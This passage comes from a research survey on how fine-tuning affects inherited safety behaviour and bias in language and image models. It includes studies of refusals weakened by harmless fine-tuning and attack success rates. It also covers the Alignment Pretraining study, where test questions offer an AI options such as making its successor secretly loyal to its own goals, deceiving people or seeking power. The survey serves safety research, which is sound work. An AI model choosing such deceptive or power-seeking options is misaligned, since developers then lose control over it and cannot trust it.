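The effect grew with model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The effect also grew with the amount of pretraining data in snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and in earlier snapshots from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens on the film-review task. This fits the theorem, since more pretraining data means a larger k. However, later snapshots have also had more training and are probably better models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the volume of data.

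### A theory for training in sequence

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replaced the pooled datasets with a model of successive training steps. They split the change in a model's share of safe replies into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current replies. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force at a given token is

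−s × Σpᵢ² + (1 − s) × Σqⱼ²

Here s is the probability of a safe reply, pᵢ are the next-token probabilities among safe replies, and qⱼ are those among unsafe ones. Suppose s is 0.9 and unsafe replies have ten equally likely opening tokens. If every safe reply opens with the same token, the force is −0.89, away from safety. If safe replies also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.08. If s is instead 0.1 and both kinds of reply have ten equally likely openings, the force is +0.08, back towards safety. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken refusals more easily when they all open the same way than when their openings vary.

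Huang and colleagues partly replicated rebound on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Safe and unsafe behaviour both reverted quickly when the models were trained on opposing data. But reversal was quick regardless of how long the first stage lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that it was faster after more training. Huang and colleagues also varied the diversity of the safety examples. Among equally safe models, those trained on less diverse examples lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary Alpaca instructions.

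Elasticity doesn't explain another of their results. They trained models for safety, reversed that training until the scores were back near their starting level, and then repeated it. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, so the weights had kept some effect of the safety training that no longer showed in the replies. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, and they say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale. Their safety training was also a short experimental stage, much lighter than a large developer's.

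*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity from whole datasets to single examples. It proposes that the examples whose training targets are furthest from the model's predictions pull it back most strongly towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, two harmless datasets of the same size could weaken safety training by very different amounts.

### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

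Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three ordinary tasks. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The table shows the share of replies judged harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.0% |
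| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 3.3% | 2.9% |

All six fine-tuned models improved at their task. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise dialogues raised its number of harmful replies from about five to about 77, while Gemma's hardly changed. Both models were trained on the same data, so dataset size alone can't explain the difference.

Specialist data has produced smaller effects elsewhere. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on about 500 legal, 500 cybersecurity and 1,100 engineering examples. Averaged over three automated attacks, the success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% after legal or cybersecurity training and to 20.0% after engineering training, while scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The rates for individual attacks are all consistent with a test set of 80 prompts. With so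 few prompts, an attack that succeeds on two more of them gains 2.5 points, so these increases could easily be chance.

Medical fine-tuning has often reduced safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with eight billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety declined in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models but consistently improved in UltraMedical.

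Even training intended to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models resist attacks in several languages by training them on another model's replies. The attack success rate rose instead, by 8.43 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.84 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.85 in Qwen3-14B.

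Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training in newer models. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and measured how often they gave harmful replies on the same benchmark of harmful instructions. The rates ranged from 24.2% for Gemma 3 12B to 62.0% for Phi-3 Medium. Without rates from before fine-tuning, these figures don't show how much safety was lost. However, when the researchers first removed the examples that their method rated riskiest, Phi-3 Medium's rate was 17.2%, compared with 59.1% when they removed examples at random. Much of the harm therefore came from a particular part of the data, as the example-level version of elasticity would suggest.

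### How much of the measured loss is real

Most of these studies use another model to judge the replies. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared such a judge with human readers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Over three runs, the share of Korean replies to harmful requests that the automatic judge flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. They detected no change in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase. The Korean rate rose just as much when the fine-tuning data contained no Korean.

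In one of the runs, three Korean readers from outside the team marked replies without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the judge. An author who read smaller samples under the same conditions found no statistically clear rise. The share of replies to harmless Korean prompts that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that the judge reacts partly to a change in style. The loss was probably real, but the judge's figure was too high.

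The researchers also replaced the fine-tuning update with two random updates of the same size. These changed the Korean rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, too little to count as a rise. The damage to refusals therefore depends on the direction that real data gives the update, not just on its size. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' argument that real fine-tuning overlaps with sensitive directions more than a random update would.

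Results also vary with training settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings. One earlier study found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, and another found that harm generally grew with more passes. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found settings that gave similar gains on new tasks with little or no forgetting, though it measured general abilities, not refusals.

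*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) states that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". The results for Gemma and UltraMedical are evidence that the loss is not inevitable, but it is common enough that downstream developers should test refusals again after any fine-tuning, in every language the product supports. Later patches can restore some of the lost safety.

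### Safety training in the first few words

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a more specific explanation than dataset size. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the pretrained Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by making them start one.

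Researchers compared the next-token probabilities of each safety-trained model with those of its pretrained version at each position in harmful replies. In both model families tested, the probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

If the opening of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.01, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that opening, the whole reply has a probability of 0.009. Safety training can keep this number low by making only the opening less likely. If fine-tuning on a harmless dataset in which every reply goes straight to the answer then raises the opening's probability to 0.2, the harmful reply's probability rises to 0.18, twenty times as high. Safety training's reliance on the opening would also explain why its gradients overlap with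 those of an unrelated task, since every training example has an opening.

Qi and colleagues tested this account by penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2 gave harmful replies in 3.2% of cases with the penalty and 23.4% without it, while the penalty lowered its summary score from 51.7 to 50.1. The penalty had a larger effect on maths, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter when Llama 2 is fine-tuned on harmless data. The account doesn't explain why the same data hardly weakened Gemma's safety training, which was similarly concentrated in the opening tokens.

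Ordinary training methods encourage this concentration in the first few tokens. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always refuses immediately during reinforcement learning is almost never penalised for what it would have written if it had not refused. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that once a reply has begun as a refusal, the pretrained model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the concentration to the training loss, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction.

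A competing explanation is that refusals depend on a small set of directions in the model's weights, which the gradients of other tasks overwrite. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe this explanation as contested because other researchers found that safety and capability updates can't be separated linearly.

Later work suggests that shallow safety training is avoidable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which a reply returns to a refusal partway through, and the model then lost less safety under harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged and standard preference training in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

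A model with shallow refusals can represent a reply as harmful and still continue writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as a reply went on. The difference was strongest at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the tokens of the reply itself.

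## Bias carried into fine-tuned image classifiers

Pretraining an image classifier takes so little compute that researchers can fine-tune both a biased base model and a clean one and compare the results. Salman and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor to train a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They use the term "bias transfer" for when a base model's bias persists after fine-tuning, and they first looked for it with a bias they had planted themselves.

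### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Researchers added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog categories and left the labels unchanged, so the square became a clue that a picture showed a dog. The method comes from backdoor attacks, but here the square represents an accidental bias whose frequency the researchers can set. They trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, on the altered pictures and another on the originals, then fine-tuned both on datasets without squares. The study's 11 target datasets range from 2,040 training pictures of flowers to 75,750 of food.

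The attack success rate counts only test pictures that the classifier got right without the square. The clean base is needed for comparison because a square can cover part of a flower and mislead any classifier. With frozen-feature fine-tuning, the square consistently caused more errors in models with the biased base than in those with the clean base. Full-network fine-tuning reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The paper presents these rates as bar charts averaged over five runs, and its text discusses the direction of the differences but not their size.

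The result for full-network fine-tuning depends partly on the network's design. The researchers repeated the test with other designs on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. The bias again carried over in frozen-feature fine-tuning, but every design other than ResNet-18 resisted it better when all the weights could change.

Adding squares to more of the dog pictures made the base model more sensitive to the squares. But after fine-tuning, the sensitivity showed no clear relation to how common the squares had been, and even a small share of altered pictures was enough for the bias to carry over. A developer who picks the base model with the weakest measured bias may therefore not get the least biased fine-tuned model.

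Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to images in all categories of the target data, so that a square no longer predicted the category. Fine-tuning the full network on this data corrected the bias, but fine-tuning with frozen features did not fully correct it.

### People beside dogs, and gender as a clue to age

Real biases are rarely as simple as a yellow square, so the researchers next used ordinary features of photographs. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to build a training set in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. A classifier trained on it was more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people. It remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether fine-tuning could change only the last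 layer or all layers.

The second study used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, to train a network to sort faces into young and old. The biased training set had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, and the unbiased one had 2,500 of each. The biased model still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on 5,000 young and 5,000 old women, which is unsurprising because the new data contained no men.

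The bias also survived fine-tuning on 2,500 pictures from each of the four groups, even when every weight could change. This is the most worrying result in the paper because the target data was balanced and as large as the data that had created the bias. In every version of the experiment, the model from the biased base was more sensitive to gender than the model from the unbiased base. Some mixes of men and women left a model less accurate on men, and others less accurate on women.

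### Biases that ImageNet already contained

The last set of experiments used unmodified ImageNet. Some of its categories have strong visual cues, such as a round yellow shape for "tennis ball" and a pattern of crossed wires for "chainlink fence". The researchers confirmed that pasting these patterns onto unrelated ImageNet pictures moved the base model's answers towards those categories. They then pasted the same patterns onto all the test pictures in CIFAR-10, which has neither category.

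Classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly across the ten categories. Those pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with frozen or unfrozen layers, predicted one category far more often than the others. CIFAR-10 has no "tennis ball" label, so the inherited sensitivity caused a different error. A developer who checked the new classifier for the base model's known mistakes could miss this error.

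The fence pattern had similar effects on classifiers of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow shape on classifiers of aircraft, birds, scenes and the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. These tests show that the classifiers are sensitive to these patterns, but not how often that sensitivity would cause errors in practice, because few real pictures of aircraft, for example, include a large yellow disc.

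### Eleven attributes of faces

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) agreed that bias can carry over but argued that a developer can often correct it with modest changes to the fine-tuning data. They also used CelebA. To get a strongly biased base, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women. For comparison, they trained three control bases to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each base to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 pictures per attribute.

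Their measure of bias starts from the false positive rate, the share of pictures without an attribute that the classifier marks as having it. The bias is the gap between two such rates:

gap = false positive rate for women − false positive rate for men

Suppose a classifier wrongly reports bags under the eyes for 10 of 100 women who don't have them, and for 56 of 100 men who don't. The gap is 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.46, which is negative because the error is more common for men. The gap does not count people whose eyebags the classifier misses. It also depends on the score required for a yes, which the researchers set so that the share of yes answers matches the true share of people with eyebags.

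For seven of the 11 attributes, the gap was no larger with the gender-trained base than with the most biased of the three controls. It was larger for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky found that a larger gap was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it had low salience, meaning it was harder to learn than gender. Bags under the eyes, for example, are harder to spot than eyeglasses. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates came from only 22 observations and had wide margins of error.

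The effect also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, which the researchers varied from 16 pictures to the full set of about 130,000. The gender-trained and control bases led to about the same gap from around 512 pictures onwards for earrings, but only at around 4,096 for eyebags, which had shown the largest effect. A network trained from random weights had a smaller gap than either, but was less accurate until it had the full set.

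Once fine-tuning converges, the choice of base model no longer matters, but some bias may remain. When trained on all 130,000 pictures, the network that started from random weights ended with the same gap as the others, so any remaining gap came from the fine-tuning data.

The figures 512 and 4,096 are not general thresholds. In one experiment on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky kept the half of the pictures in which the objects best predicted a person's gender. Increasing the number of these pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between the biased and control bases, though this experiment used a different measure of bias. The researchers suspect that in data this skewed, relying on gender still improves the model's predictions. More data helps only if relying on the association leads to errors on that data.

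### Changing what the fine-tuning data contains

To supply such a reason, Wang and Russakovsky varied the share of women among the people with an attribute in the fine-tuning pictures. For the eyebags task, they used 1,024 fine-tuning pictures and changed the share either by using different pictures or by reweighting the existing ones. In the test pictures, they kept the share of women among people with eyebags fixed at 20%. The table shows the results for MoCo, a publicly available base model trained on unlabeled pictures. Accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random picture with eyebags higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5.

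| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | AUC, different pictures | Gap, different pictures | AUC, reweighted pictures | Gap, reweighted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

If 400 of the fine-tuning pictures showed eyebags, raising women's share of them from 20% to 30% would mean replacing 40 men who have eyebags with 40 women who do. Replacing pictures this way cut the gap by about two-fifths with no visible loss of accuracy. Raising the share to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting needs no new pictures. In the same example, it would reach 30% by counting each of the 80 women with eyebags about 1.7 times as much as each of the 320 men. It reduced the gap less than replacing pictures did, perhaps because it repeats the same few women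 instead of adding variety.

The researchers fine-tuned a model pretrained on scenes to recognise chairs, using 5,000 COCO pictures. Raising the share of women among the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% shrank the gap from −0.024 to −0.002, while AUC stayed at 0.84. Changes in the mix had a less regular and less clear effect than on CelebA. With only 128 CelebA pictures, the mix had to change more to reduce the gap by the same amount.

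A similar approach worked for groups that the base model had never learned to recognise. The researchers treated pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair, as two versions of one category, and pretrained each base on only one version. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures with equal numbers of both, AUC on the version missing from pretraining was 0.124 lower than with a base that had learned it, and the deficit fell to 0.036 with 1,024 pictures. In a harder test, the missing version made up only 10% of the positive examples. A modest increase in that share, to 30%, closed the deficit in only six of 12 pairs with 128 pictures and eight of 12 with 1,024.

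Another test used photographs of everyday objects from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse dataset. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a model pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on more diverse pictures. Doubling the Dollar Street share, which takes only about 13 more of its pictures, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. These accuracies are very low, even with five guesses allowed per picture, so the comparison is weak evidence about a usable product.

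All these corrections require a developer to know which association to look for and its direction. Adding women would reduce the gap for eyebags but increase it for blond hair, which CelebA associates with women. The developer must also know the gender of the people in the fine-tuning pictures and have a labelled test set to choose among mixes. Wang and Russakovsky tried 11 mixes per task. They warn that a real task probably involves several biases at once, and that correcting them may require conflicting changes.

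### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. Freezing explains part of the difference, because frozen-feature fine-tuning can only reweight what the lower layers produce. If those layers mix the yellow square with useful signs of a dog, a new last layer can't fully separate them. When Salman and colleagues let every weight change and put squares in the target data, the bias disappeared.

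However, freezing can't explain the bias in their studies of people with dogs, of gender and age, and of ImageNet's own cues, because it persisted with every layer trainable. Freezing also doesn't always preserve bias. Wang and Russakovsky cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that, in a comparable case with 130,216 pictures, retraining only the last layer can help a model overcome a false association.

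What the fine-tuning pictures cover explains more than how many there are. The cat and dog pictures contained no people, and CIFAR-10 contained nothing designed to break the link between a fence pattern and a label. As in the linear model, training on examples that don't involve a bias does little to change it. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures were not enough to remove ImageNet's biases, whereas with around 512 portraits, the choice of base model no longer mattered for earrings. The portraits showed both men and women, with and without earrings, so they directly tested the association between earrings and gender.

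The papers varied the strength of the correlation at different stages of training, so their results can both be right even though they seem to disagree. Salman and colleagues changed how often the square appeared in the pretraining data and found no clear effect on the fine-tuned model. Wang and Russakovsky changed how strongly gender predicted the attribute in the fine-tuning data and found a clear effect. Together, the results suggest that a developer should first examine the fine-tuning data, which is also the part the developer controls.

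The study of gender and age is the hardest to reconcile, because the bias persisted even though its target data covered men and women of both ages equally. The task is a likely reason, since Wang and Russakovsky deliberately left "young" out of their 11 attributes because it looks different in men and women. Their results therefore don't cover the case in which Salman and colleagues found the most stubborn bias. Salman and colleagues' base model had also learned the same task, with the false association built into its answers, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's biased base model had learned to recognise gender and nothing about earrings. Training settings may also have contributed, since Wang and Russakovsky searched over 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues list a single setting for their face experiments. Running the age task with the same search would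 help to separate these explanations, but nobody has yet done so.

### Larger vision and vision-language models

Both papers used ResNets, which are small by current standards. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) included CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from about 400 million pairs. The researchers measured how similar each model's internal representations were for pairs of picture sets, such as cars alone and cars with a woman. They then compared the ranking of these similarities before and after fine-tuning, with a score of 1 meaning that the order did not change.

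After fine-tuning on COCO, CLIP scored 0.867 and ResNet-18 scored 0.067. CLIP scored lower, at 0.65, after fine-tuning on the much larger Open Images dataset. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models keep more of their earlier associations when the fine-tuning dataset is smaller. But ResNet-18 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.343 on Open Images, and they used different test pictures for the two datasets. A high score also doesn't prove inheritance, since the fine-tuning data could contain the same stereotypes. In a separate test, CLIP's tendency to associate men with surfboards and women with fashion fell from 1.03 to 0.58 after fine-tuning on Open Images. The same tendency rose from 0.74 to 1.04 in a ResNet-50 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

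Pretraining can also leave a model slightly less biased than training from scratch would. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much vision transformers, now a common design for image models, rely on an object's position in a picture. The fine-tuned models inherited some reliance on position from ImageNet pretraining, but slightly less than models trained from scratch on the same data showed.

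The largest recent test of bias transfer in vision-language models found no reliable effect. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP models, similar in accuracy but different in bias, to the same language model, Phi-3, to make systems that describe pictures and answer questions about them. They froze both models in each system and trained only a small network between them, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions and instructions. None of the 28 rank correlations between the CLIP models' bias and the finished systems' bias was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

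Ramos and colleagues attribute this to convergence. All ten systems had to translate pictures into a form that the same frozen language model could use, and their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the base model's bias becomes "largely irrelevant". With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderate link. It also couldn't detect a bias that all ten CLIP models share, because such a bias would not make one system differ from another. And systems with high overall similarity can still differ in how they treat a particular group.

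*SpurLens* (2025) provides evidence of the opposite for a different kind of bias, reliance on an object's usual surroundings to recognise it. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of the image encoder in Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. When the usual surroundings were missing, these classifiers lost about as much accuracy as the complete model did, which suggests that much of the bias was already present before the language model processed the encoder's output.

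When a product uses a CLIP-type model without fine-tuning, for example to search for pictures, no further training dilutes the model's bias, so the choice of model matters a great deal. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that biases in the internal representations of such models carried into their search results. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the pretraining dataset predicted social bias better than any other factor examined, while the network's design had little effect. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models.

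A developer who wants to compare base models also has to choose the right test pictures. Ramos and colleagues measured gender bias in 29 CLIP models and found that the fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. A general bias score may therefore be a poor predictor of bias in a product with a narrow use.

Some biases are also invisible to anyone who inspects the pictures. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that image models pick up traces of the camera and of file compression because these traces correlate with what a picture shows. For instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots. To test the cause, the researchers saved ImageNet pictures at 22 compression settings and varied how strongly each category was tied to one setting. The stronger the tie, the more the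 resulting model relied on compression to recognise objects, and the more sensitive it became to other traces, such as resizing.

A developer can't balance fine-tuning data against a cue that nobody has noticed, so Wang and Russakovsky's remedy would not help here. As a partial alternative, Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to existing models, including CLIP, and trained it to hide compression settings while keeping the rest of the representation close to the original. The layer also reduced sensitivity to traces they had not targeted, and recognition of ordinary pictures stayed the same or improved slightly. They tested the models' representations without fine-tuning them for new tasks, and say it remains open how strongly these traces affect downstream tasks.

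## Tendencies that fine-tuned language models keep from pretraining

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a large language model twice, once with a bias and once without. A cheaper way to vary the base model is to take two existing models and swap the datasets used to fine-tune them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method, which they call cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people and that language models also show.

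### Exchanging the instruction data of two models

The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's makers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant. T5's makers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

They tested 32 biases by comparing a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt that tends to bias people. In the test for anchoring, or over-reliance on a number mentioned earlier, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The biasing version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score in simplified form is

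k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt, a₂ is the answer to the biasing one, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means that the model shows the human bias. A model that answers 50% and then 70% in the anchoring test scores 0.29.

The table gives scores for three of the 32 biases, averaged over the three seeds. These biases illustrate different patterns and are not a representative sample.

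| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

How strongly a fine-tuned model shows the framing effect, in which a choice changes with the wording of the same facts, depends on its base model. The same is true of belief bias, which means judging an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. Loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains, depends on the instruction data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored at least 0.02 for loss aversion, and all six trained on Flan scored at most 0.01.

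To judge the 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and checked which models lay close together. For one model, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score of a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping explains nothing.

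Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only the grouping by base beat 95% of random reshuffles. Both values are low. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same instruction data were only 4% closer to each other than to the rest. The base had more influence than the instruction data, but knowing a model's base still tells us little about its exact scores.

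When the researchers compared scores on individual scenarios instead of averages per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 against 0.034, and both groupings passed the test. Scores also varied with the random seed. Three runs of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group), so a developer who measures one fine-tuned model may learn more about that run than about the base model.

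The main runs used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices limit how much fine-tuning can change a model, so the results may overstate the base model's influence. As a partial check, Itzhak and colleagues analysed six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B by training all the weights, and these also grouped by base model. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining text.

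A tendency that a fine-tuned model keeps from pretraining may not show up in tests of the base model. On belief bias with valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before its makers fine-tuned it and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Some of the change may have a simpler explanation. Both base models scored close to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so they may not have been able to handle the question format. In either case, a developer who tests only the base model could miss the problem.

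### Pretraining on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining a model on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting control makes it more likely to act that way itself. They trained their own models, at about $35,000 each, to isolate the effect of the pretraining text. If such accounts do have this effect, warnings about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could be partly self-fulfilling.

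Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model used unfiltered text, and another used text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more used the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems choose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

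The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option. The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference tuning. The table covers the 2,671 questions on which the researchers had based the artificial documents. When they measured the rates after fine-tuning, they added an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

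| Text about AI in the base model's training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra aligned examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Extra misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Extra misaligned examples in a short final stage | 74% | 43% |

The gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned examples was 36 points before fine-tuning and 25 points, or about 70% of the original gap, after it. With other instructions, about 61% to 81% of the gap remained. The models had not just memorised answers to the test questions, because the rates after fine-tuning were 31% and 7% on the 1,503 questions without matching documents.

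The persistence may be partly due to what the fine-tuning data left out. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the model itself. As in the linear model, data unrelated to a tendency is unlikely to change it much. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and fine-tuning aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap.

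The model that read extra misaligned examples throughout had a higher rate than the ordinary model before fine-tuning but a lower one afterwards, 21% against 34%. Its final rate was also lower than the filtered model's. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the model's rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading misaligned examples at the same frequency, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that.

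Misaligned examples had the expected lasting effect when they came late in training, even though there were only about a tenth as many of them. The timing of the text therefore seems to matter more than its amount. The researchers pretrained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of this result.

Other effects of the pretraining text were weaker or absent after fine-tuning. Differences in personality traits such as Machiavellianism mostly disappeared. Fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice made all the tested versions broadly misaligned, even the one pretrained on aligned examples.

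The researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data (multiple-choice questions and Python code). The misalignment rates stayed almost unchanged, with no return to the rates from before fine-tuning. The elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues would predict some return, so this is evidence against applying it to every kind of safety behaviour.

In the test, a fairly weak model only chooses between two written options, so the results are little evidence of what a capable agent would do over a long task.

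### Social bias in the base or in the fine-tuning data

For classifiers built on language models, several studies found that the fine-tuning data matters more than the base model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify a person's occupation from an online biography and, separately, to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In the first task, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose original biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The pronouns had been removed from the text, so the classifier relied on other clues.

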